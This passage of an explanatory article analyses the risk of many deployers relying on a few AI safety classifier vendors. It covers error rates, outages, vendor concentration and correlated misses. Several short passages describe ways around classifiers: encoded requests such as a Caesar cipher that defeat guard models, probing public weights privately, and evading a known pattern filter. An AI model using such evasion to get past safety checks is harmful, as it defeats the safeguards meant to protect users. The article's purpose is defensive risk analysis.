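# Systemic risk from reliance on a few safety classifier vendors

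## What is a safety classifier, and how can it fail?

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels content as allowed or not allowed. The content may be a request to an AI system, the system's answer, or a post on a social network. Many recent safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples to return a verdict instead of a reply.

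A company that wants to put a chatbot in front of its customers can build a classifier of its own. To many teams that looks like a six-month detour from the actual product, according to tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails* (2026), a post on a personal software blog, whereas a vendor offers a free tier and a five-minute integration. A vendor here means any organisation that supplies a safety classifier, paid or free. A deployer is a company that puts a vendor's classifier into its own product. When many deployers rely on the same vendor, a single fault can harm all of them and their users together, and "systemic risk" in what follows means that risk. (The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for something else.)

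### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a mother asks a pharmacy's chatbot how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a six-year-old. A classifier, the input check, reads her question before the language model does and can stop the exchange there. If the question passes, the model writes an answer. A second classifier, the output check, reads that answer before it appears on her screen and can also stop the exchange.

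Her question is harmless, but it shares most of its words with a question from someone planning a poisoning. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model from the company Astroware AI, describes telling such requests apart as the central difficulty for classifiers, since the vocabulary of weapons, fraud or self-harm also appears in journalism, teaching, legal work and victim support. A classifier that relies on keywords will catch many harmful requests but also block many harmless ones like the mother's.

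AI agents, which call other software to carry out tasks, need more checkpoints than chatbots do. Microsoft supports four for agents: the user's input, the instruction the agent proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output.

A deployer can use a vendor's classifier in several ways. The vendor may host it as a service, to which the deployer sends each text over the internet. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs a free service of this kind (OpenAI, *Moderation*). The classifier may also come with a cloud provider's language models by default. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a filter checks prompts and answers for all the models Azure sells directly, except audio models (Microsoft, *Content filtering overview*). Only customers whom Microsoft has approved may switch it off. Or the vendor may publish the classifier's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that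 the deployer can run it on its own machines.

One vendor's safety filter can run on another company's classifier. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* states that the filter Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers its customers runs Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model whose weights Meta publishes. The automation company UiPath sells a harmful-content check that runs on Microsoft's classifier, according to UiPath's *May 2026* (2026) release notes. A business that buys this check from UiPath therefore depends on Microsoft for it, even if the business does not know this.

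### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers produce a score, then block content that scores above a threshold. OpenAI's service gives text or an image a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, with a higher score meaning greater confidence that the content belongs in that category. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence.

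Two errors are possible. A false positive is harmless content that the classifier blocks. A false negative, or miss, is harmful content that it lets through. Lowering the threshold cuts misses and adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse, so that for any given classifier a deployer can buy less of one error only with more of the other. A better classifier improves both at once, but it still has a threshold, and somebody still has to set it. (Vendors have their own reasons for preferring one error, which a later section takes up.)

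Some vendors use grades instead of a number. Microsoft's filter sorts content into safe, low, medium and high severity, and the deployer picks the grade at which blocking starts. It is easy to mix up the strict and lenient ends of this scale. An older Microsoft guide, *Content filtering*, correctly describes blocking from "low" upwards as the strictest configuration, but a newer Microsoft page labels the same setting "least restrictive".

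A single threshold also produces different error rates for different harms, because accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores that combine precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged), where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.95 for sexual content but 0.67 for self-harm instructions.

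### A million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier misses 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

Suppose a classifier screens one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 900 of the harmful requests and misses 100. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 1%. About 92% of the 10,890 requests it blocks are therefore harmless.

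This follows from the rarity of harm. Write p for the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), m for the miss rate and f for the false positive rate. The share of blocked requests that are harmful, the precision, is then

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When p is small, the second term in the bracket is a small percentage of nearly everything, and it swamps the first, which is a large percentage of almost nothing. With the same classifier and the same million requests, changing only the base rate gives:

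| Harmful share of requests | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |

The low rows are the realistic ones for a general-purpose product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compares detecting these messages to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21%.

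The example's miss rate is close to what developers measure. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average over seven benchmarks, though its developers argue that most of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark used to test 18 guard models, PolyGuard-8B was one of the better performers and missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts. The example's 1% false positive rate is lower than either model's, as HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and PolyGuard 9.11%. With both of HaloGuard's error rates, precision in the example would fall to about 2%. But benchmarks may overstate false positives in ordinary use, because they often include harmless prompts designed to look harmful, while most ordinary traffic is about things like recipes and spreadsheets. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026),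 a paper on measuring defences against AI-enabled deception, makes this point and recommends estimating precision from the deployment's own harmless traffic.

That paper also shows that a defence with a low false positive rate can still have low precision. If 0.1% of inputs are harmful and the defence catches 90% of them, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that only 47.4% of the inputs it flags are harmful. Low precision is not inevitable, however. Meta reports that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook in the first half of 2026 was correct, but this figure covers all of its enforcement rather than any one classifier, so it is weak evidence of what a classifier can do alone.

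False positives outnumber misses, but they don't necessarily do more harm. Suppose a classifier screens a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and the deployer lowers the threshold so that the miss rate halves to 5% and the false positive rate doubles to 2%. The classifier now catches 50 more harmful requests a day and blocks 9,990 more harmless ones, roughly 200 for each extra catch. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for instructions to make a nerve agent, but it is absurd if they are for rude jokes.

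The harm from a false positive also depends on what happens to a flagged query. Azure's filter returns an error. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sends some flagged queries to a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal. OpenAI advises deployers to use its scores as signals for their own policy rather than block automatically.

### When the classifier does not answer

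A classifier can also fail by returning no verdict, because the service is down or too slow, or because the connection breaks. The deployer's software then either lets every request through, which is called failing open, or blocks every request, which is called failing closed. According to tianpan.co, most teams discover which of the two they have chosen during the incident.

Vendors have different defaults for what happens when a classifier fails. Azure's filter fails open, meaning that if it is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes unfiltered. Microsoft tells developers to check for an error message inside the response. The response otherwise carries the usual success code, so deployers who don't check won't know that the filter failed. Google Cloud's classifier service, Model Armor, also fails open when integrated with Google's Gemini models, according to Google Cloud's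 *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. If Cloudflare's classifier doesn't respond, the outcome depends on the deployer's settings. Cloudflare blocks the request if the deployer has set any category of harm to "block", but lets it proceed if the deployer has set categories only to "flag". The software company MuleSoft, which connects its customers to Amazon's classifier, rejects requests by default when that classifier fails and offers failing open as an option.

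Failing open and failing closed both carry risks. In the million-request example, an hour's outage affects about 41,700 requests. A chatbot that fails open lets through about 38 harmful requests that the classifier would have caught. One that fails closed turns away about 41,600 harmless requests, four times as many as the classifier wrongly blocks in a full day. If nobody exploits the outage to send more harmful requests, failing open seems to do little damage by comparison. TrueFoundry, which sells software for routing AI traffic, recommends it as an intermediate step while a deployer is rolling out its checks.

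A safety check can stay off for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled blocking and logging on one stream of traffic for eleven months.

### How one vendor's fault reaches many deployers

The failures described so far could happen to a company that built a classifier only for its own use. When companies share a classifier, the same fault can affect many products. That fault may be a blind spot, over-blocking, an outage, a bad update, unannounced retraining, or the withdrawal of the service.

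A shared blind spot is a kind of harmful content that a classifier misses wherever it runs. The guard models in *TRACE* remained vulnerable to encoded requests, such as those written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. An encoding that defeats one deployer's copy of a guard model defeats every copy with the same settings, and if the weights are public, an attacker can test encodings privately beforehand. Unsupported languages can create a similar gap. The guard model behind Cloudflare's filter supports eight languages, so every deployer that uses the filter has uncertain coverage of other languages.

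A shared classifier can also wrongly block harmless requests in every product that relies on it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the company changed the biology safeguards in August, switches to a weaker model after biology questions fell by about 85% across its product surfaces in the company's tests. Although Anthropic was supplying its own products in this case, a single change by the supplier affected the responses users got when they asked about lab results or symptoms, and users could not have made that change themselves.

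When a hosted classifier goes down, every deployer that depends on it fails open or closed at the same moment (a later section covers real outages). Updates also come from the vendor. On July 20, 2026, Google upgraded Model Armor's filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, aiming to reduce false positives, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. A worse version would have reached deployers just as quickly.

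Silent retraining means that a vendor changes its classifier without telling deployers or offering them the old version. The damage can be hard to trace because the deployer has changed nothing. Suppose a deployer blocks text that scores 0.7 or higher. If the new classifier gives harmless text slightly higher scores, the false positive rate might rise from 1% to 2% even though the threshold is the same. OpenAI warns in general terms that it plans to upgrade its underlying model continuously and that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating. In May 2026, Google began to let deployers choose among versions of Model Armor's filters, but those who chose the "Stable" setting still move to a new version automatically when Google promotes one, as it did in most regions that September.

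Finally, a vendor can withdraw a classifier. Unlike the other faults, this one may come with notice. Google will retire the first two versions of its filters in most regions on December 17, 2026, and Google Cloud has told deployers who selected them by version number to migrate before then.

A deployer's exposure depends on where the classifier runs. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines is unaffected by the vendor's outages, and nobody can retrain or withdraw its copy remotely. But that copy still has the same blind spots and over-blocks the same content as every other copy of those weights.

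### Why arriving together matters

Sharing a classifier can make deployers fail at the same time, even if it doesn't raise the average number of failures. Suppose 100 deployers each have a 1% chance of a serious classifier failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one deployer fails per day, and ten or more should fail on the same day less than once in ten thousand years. If all 100 depend on one classifier that fails on 1% of days, the average is still one failure per day, but all 100 deployers fail together about once every 100 days.

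The variance captures the difference. For n deployers, each failing with probability q, and a correlation r between any two of them, the variance of the number that fail on a given day is

nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)r].

Suppose 100 deployers each use a safety classifier that has a 1% chance of failing. The variance in the number of failures is 0.99 if the failures are independent (r = 0) and 99 if all the deployers share one classifier (r = 1). A correlation of only 0.1 already raises the variance to about 10.8, so deployers can use classifiers from different vendors and still carry much of the risk if those classifiers tend to fail together.

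Suppose two chatbots use classifiers with the error rates from the million-request example. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the mother with the paracetamol question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being blocked by both chatbots. If the chatbots share a classifier and its settings, that chance rises to 1 in 100. Sharing also lowers the chance that the poisoner gets a harmful request past at least one chatbot from 19% to 10%, although a request that gets past the shared classifier works on both.

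## How concentrated is the supply of safety classifiers?

Many organisations sell or publish safety classifiers, and leading AI developers build their own, so a few vendors do not dominate the overall supply. It is concentrated in three narrower areas: tools that recognise known images of child sexual abuse, the filter that Microsoft turns on for its cloud customers, and the few language models from which developers build guard models.

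Market share, the usual measure of concentration, would miss much of the supply of safety classifiers because it is based on sales. OpenAI gives its classifier away, as Google did with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. Microsoft bundles its filter with the models it hosts. A company can also download a guard model's weights and run it without telling anyone. Counts of users, products and default settings are cruder than market shares, but they include free and bundled classifiers.

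### Known images of child abuse

Some of the clearest adoption figures come from child safety. The Tech Coalition is an industry body whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* gives 2025 survey results from 57 of its 60 members. To find known abuse images, 37 of those members (65%) used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, 21 used Safer Hash from the nonprofit Thorn, 13 used PDQ, which Meta published, and 17 used their own systems. Those numbers add up to 88, so at least 11 members must have used more than one tool.

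These tools match images rather than classify them. Once somebody has identified an abusive image, the tool turns it into a hash, a short code that serves as its fingerprint, and the hash goes on a list. When a user uploads a picture, the platform computes its hash and checks the list. A match is strong evidence of abuse, but the method can't find images that nobody has listed, such as new photographs. To find those, the platform needs a classifier, which estimates from the picture itself whether it shows abuse.

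Classifiers have spread quickly among the same companies. The number of members using them on images rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, and on video from 4 to 32. These totals count members regardless of which classifier they use, so they don't show how concentrated the supply of classifiers is, and neither does the 65% figure for PhotoDNA. That figure may not even represent image matching outside the Coalition, because the Coalition sublicenses PhotoDNA to companies, which makes it easier for members to adopt. Even among members, video matching is less concentrated, and 15 of them use the most common tool, Safer Hash.

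Platforms that rely on the same list alone will all miss an image that isn't on it, even if their matching tools differ. The Tech Coalition counted 22 members that check uploads against a list from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and 18 that use one from Thorn.

### What the large clouds turn on

A company that rents a language model from a cloud provider may get a safety classifier with it, as Microsoft's Azure customers do by default. For text models from OpenAI, the default filter blocks prompts and answers that the classifiers grade as medium or high severity for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. It also checks prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers for those four harms on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. Customers who keep the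 default therefore share the same classifiers and blocking threshold, along with any weaknesses in languages outside those eight, such as Polish.

Google, by contrast, leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to its *Safety settings*, which cites the models' "inherent safety" as the reason. Google always blocks content that endangers children. The same default applies on Google's business cloud, where the fixed filters also block personal data, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. A code sample on that page still marks the medium threshold as the default, so a developer could believe that a filter is on when it is off. Google also promises not to update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, which protects deployers who use the filter from unannounced retraining.

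Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service have to set up the general content filter themselves and name it in their requests to a model, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. They can also use the filter without any Bedrock model, so it may be used with models that Amazon does not host. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes checks that do not depend on the customer: automated detection of child abuse images, and separate offline checks for misuse of most OpenAI models and of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

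Of the three providers, only Microsoft applies a general-purpose classifier by default. A fault in Google's or Amazon's optional filter would affect only the deployers who turned it on. But deployers who leave those filters off and add no other safeguard depend more heavily on the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and every other deployer of that model depends on the same training.

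### Larger firms buy the independents

Many AI security startups have been acquired since 2024. The research company Forrester counted eight acquisitions in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion in total, in *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. In 2026, the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Two weeks later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026) reported another purchase. CrowdStrike, which already owned Pangea, then agreed to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, according to Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026).

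| Buyer | Firm bought | Reported value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million | by autumn 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | by autumn 2025 |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million | by autumn 2025 |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | by autumn 2025 |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million | by autumn 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | by autumn 2025 |
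| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | by autumn 2025 |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million | by autumn 2025 |
| Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | – | August 2026 |
| Fortinet | Virtue AI | – | August 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495 million together | November 2026 |

Some of the values are estimates. Check Point, for instance, did not disclose what it was paying for Lakera, according to CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera*. Not all of these firms mainly sell classifiers. Forrester lists Lakera for its guardrails, but lists Robust Intelligence for testing whether models are sound.

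Ten buyers acquired the twelve firms in the table, and many of those buyers compete with one another, so the purchases have not produced a dominant seller. Forrester expects the buyers to build prompt filtering into firewalls and other security products that companies already own. A company may then get its AI filter from the firm that secures its network, and one bad update could disable both the filter and the network's protection. Investors are still backing independent firms such as HiddenLayer, which raised $100 million in September (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*).

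### Four layers of dependence

Counting vendors can hide a shared dependence, because vendors build on one another's work. A classifier has a vendor, a base model the vendor built it from, labeled training data, and a host that runs the machines. Concentration can arise at any of these four layers.

Three companies could use safety classifiers from three different vendors and still all rely on one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Suppose one runs Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B on its own machines, another buys Cloudflare's filter, and a third runs NVIDIA's Nemotron Guard. Cloudflare's filter is Llama Guard 3 8B, and both that model and Nemotron Guard are derived from Llama 3.1. The training data differ more, since NVIDIA used its own dataset. Hosting differs too, so a Cloudflare outage would affect only the company using Cloudflare's filter.

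The 18 guard models in *TRACE* belong to nine product lines, several of which come in more than one size. The table shows what each line was derived from.

| Guard model | Developer | Base model family | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1–4 | Meta | Llama | HH-RLHF and in-house data; version 4 in-house only |
| Nemotron Guard | NVIDIA | Llama | NVIDIA's own safety dataset |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma | HH-RLHF and in-house data |
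| WildGuard | Ai2 | Mistral | WildGuardTrain |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | In-house data |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen | In-house data |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Qwen | XGuard-Train-Open-200K and in-house data |
| Octopus | Alibaba | Qwen | S-Eval |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | Qwen | PolyGuardMix |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding up the squares. Dividing one by that sum gives an effective number of suppliers,

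N = 1 / Σsᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the share of supplier i. If nine suppliers each had an equal share, N would be 9. Grouped by developer, with PolyGuard's joint team counted separately, the nine lines give an N of 5.4. Grouped by base model family they give 3.5, because four lines descend from Qwen and two from Llama. These are shares of products rather than of traffic. If most deployers chose Llama Guard, the real concentration would be much higher.

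Developers may have a good reason to build on the same base model. In *TRACE*, guard models built on Qwen generally did better than models of similar size built on Llama, Gemma or Mistral. If that result holds, competition to make better classifiers will push more vendors towards Qwen. However, one of the three language models that labelled the benchmark was a Qwen model, so Qwen-based guards may have scored higher just because they agree with it more often.

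### Borrowed data and borrowed labels

Vendors with different base models can still train on the same data. Meta used HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about chatbot answers that Anthropic released, to build the first three versions of Llama Guard, and Google used it to build ShieldGemma. How much this overlap matters depends on which parts of the data each developer used. Developers who use the same prompts but label them differently share gaps in coverage, but not necessarily a definition of harmful content.

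Shared labels link classifiers more directly, because labels determine what a classifier learns to treat as harmful. The dataset for ExpGuard, a guard model for finance, medicine and law, relied on products from several companies. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *ExpGuard* that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the harmful specialist prompts and a Mistral model wrote answers that complied with selected prompts. The team also drew on HH-RLHF and on Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset. Models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba then sorted each item into one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. The team kept an item only if at least two of the three models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the specialist items.

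Choi and colleagues picked labelling models from three companies so that the models would be less likely to misread the same technical term. This is a sensible precaution, but an error that two of the three models share will still pass the vote and enter the training data.

The business software company ServiceNow also used another developer's model for its guard model, *AprielGuard* (2025), generating unsafe examples partly with Mistral's Mixtral. Its developers note that some other guard models rely on synthetic data from closed models such as GPT-4. A deployer therefore can't infer much from a vendor's name about where a classifier's judgements came from. The next section examines whether shared ancestry and shared data lead to shared errors.

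### One host behind several products

At the hosting layer, intermediaries can make one service look like several. MuleSoft, like UiPath, offers its customers Microsoft's classifier, and it also offers Amazon's. WSO2, another integration company, offers Microsoft's classifier to customers who have an Azure subscription, according to its *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*. A business that screened one product through UiPath and another through WSO2 would appear to have two suppliers, but an outage of Microsoft's service could affect both products.

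A deployer can add a second vendor and still depend on a single host. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as well as Amazon's own filter. A deployer that ran gpt-oss-safeguard on Bedrock as a backup for Amazon's filter would have two separately built classifiers from two vendors, but a Bedrock outage could disable both.

### How much choice deployers have

Deployers who want to avoid a shared classifier have plenty of alternatives. Besides those in the table, IBM publishes Granite Guardian, built on its own Granite models. Vendors also differ in what they cover. Lakera advertised support for more than 100 languages, according to CyberScoop, and Qwen3Guard covers up to 119 languages and dialects. Specialist classifiers can outperform general-purpose ones in their own field. ExpGuard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers in a test annotated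 by experts in finance, medicine and law, though ExpGuard's developers designed the test.

Leading AI developers also supply classifiers for their own models. Anthropic ships filters with Claude, and when Google hosts Claude it adds a separate classifier that checks the images users send for child abuse, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. The two overlap only in part, since Google's classifier checks neither text nor Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters would still run if Google's classifier failed, but Google's classifier would not catch a dangerous text question that Anthropic's filters missed.

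## Do classifiers from different vendors make the same mistakes?

Classifiers from different vendors probably make many of the same mistakes. Language models from different companies fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance, and many safety classifiers are language models. There is less direct evidence. A large audit of commercial moderation services reports how much harmful content each one missed, but not how often two of them missed the same item.

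### What a second classifier adds

Suppose a deployer sends every request to two classifiers and blocks it if either one objects. A harmful request gets through only if both miss it, and the share that does so, the joint miss rate, is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' miss rates, and their product is the share of requests both would miss if their misses were unrelated. ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one classifier doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 if both miss exactly the same requests. Multiplying ρ by the square root converts it to a share of requests.

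If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful content, the share they both miss depends on the correlation between their misses (ρ). They jointly miss 1% at ρ = 0, 4.6% at ρ = 0.4, and 10% at ρ = 1, where the second classifier is useless. At ρ = 0.4, the second classifier still catches 54% of what the first misses, which is well worth having, but a deployer who assumed independence would have expected 90%.

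The correlation ρ can reach 1 only when the two classifiers have equal miss rates. When the rates differ, even a modest correlation can mean that the weaker classifier misses everything the better one misses. For example, if one misses 5% and the other 20%, this happens when ρ is about 0.46, the highest value it can take. The formula assumes that both classifiers read the same text, so it does not describe an input check followed by an output check.

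Blocking a request when either classifier flags it increases false positives. Two classifiers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block 1.99% of them if their errors are independent, and about 1.6% if their errors are correlated at ρ = 0.4. The combined rate is lower with correlation because the two classifiers more often block the same harmless requests.

In the earlier example of a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, an independent second classifier catches 90 more harmful requests and blocks 9,890 more harmless ones. At ρ = 0.4, it catches 54 more and blocks about 5,930 more. Both cases work out to about 110 harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one caught, because the correlation reduces both numbers by the same proportion. But misses and false positives can have different correlations. If misses are correlated at 0.4 and false positives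 are independent, the second classifier blocks about 183 harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches.

(A deployer could instead block only when both classifiers fire. At ρ = 0.4 that cuts false positives to about 0.4% and raises misses to 15.4%.)

### Some cases are hard for everyone

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software safer, they proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking a majority vote. The promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

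Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how strong that assumption is. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programmers who might do the job whose program would fail on input x. If you pick two of them at random, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

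The first term on the right is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard, so in practice even programs written separately fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same arithmetic applies to classifiers. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy and a typical classifier misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it misses 55% of those, for an overall miss rate of 10%. Two such classifiers, built independently, would both miss 0.25% of the easy requests and about 30% of the hard ones, or 3.25% overall. That is more than three times the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates, and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.25.

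Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 trial cases, and then the researchers ran all of them on a million more.

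Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Many of the joint failures involved one program from each university, so students sharing a campus doesn't explain the overlap. For example, more than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen.

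Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may make the overlap worse. Unusual mistakes tend to show up in tests and get fixed, leaving the common ones that most tests miss. Vendors who tune their classifiers on the same public benchmarks could likewise be left with the same mistakes. Advocates of the voting method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that voting may deliver less reliability than the theory predicts.

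Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The study combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures.

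Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three, although one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases and the worst trio on 419. A vote among three corrects one program's mistake only if neither of the other two shares it.

### Two judges worth 1.3

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, counted joint misses in a setting much closer to safety classification. The test set contained 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, of which 560 were labelled "block". Yang compared a rule-based filter, which searches text for 174 fixed patterns, with general-purpose language models acting as judges.

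| Pair | Own miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |
| Rule-based filter and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |

The formula above gives a ρ of about 0.43 for the two judges and close to zero for the filter and the judge.

Yang turns such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". Write P for the observed joint miss rate and g for the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). The measure is then

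n = ln P / ln g.

This is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would jointly miss as much as the real layers do. The two judges are equivalent to 1.32 independent layers, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent one would. The filter and the judge are equivalent to 2.06, because they have slightly fewer joint misses than they would if their misses were independent. Three judges from the same vendor are equivalent to only 1.47.

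This number can overstate what a second layer adds when the layers differ in quality. If one layer misses 5% and the other misses 20%, with complete overlap, the result is 1.3 layers even though the weaker one adds nothing. Yang therefore reports beside each value the floor that complete overlap would produce. For the two judges in the table that floor is 1.00, so their extra third of a layer comes from misses that don't overlap.

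A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the combined system. When Yang added another set of rules to the filter, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting cases referred to a human as misses. But the filter and any three of the judges together missed exactly the same cases as before, because the judges had already caught everything the new rules caught.

This evidence does not justify advising every deployer to buy a list of patterns. There were only seven joint misses, and Yang states that the data did not establish independence. The filter's developers had used two of the three collections of cases to tune or patch it, and on the third it missed 52.9% of the actions labelled "block". On a further collection from another team, the pairs of filter and judge fell about midway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the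 filter, which a person who knows its patterns can do.

### Does it help to change vendor?

Both judges in the table came from the same vendor, which might explain their overlap. Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, alongside judges from two American companies. Pairs that included the DeepSeek judge came to 1.31 to 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs from a single vendor. Yang concluded that changing vendor gave no clear advantage.

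Results for code-writing models are more encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs written by different models gave 43% of the reliability gain expected if their failures were independent, compared with under 30% when one model wrote all three. Using five programs instead of three raised the share only from 43% to 44%.

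*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Models of similar size also agreed more.

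These percentages can't be used directly in the joint-miss formula. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on exam questions, which have several wrong answers. A classifier can be wrong about a harmful request only by allowing it, so the relevant measure for two classifiers is how often both allow the same harmful request.

They also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures, which weakens the hope that competition will produce variety. Better classifiers can still leave fewer joint misses. Two classifiers that each miss 5% with ρ = 0.6 jointly miss 3.1%, compared with 4.6% for the earlier pair. But the second classifier now misses 62% of what the first misses, up from 46%, so it adds less.

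Several vendors' guard models descend from the same few model families, so switching vendors may not change the underlying model family. Different vendors also typically train on overlapping public data, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI systems that write and check software.

### Vendors that disagree all the time

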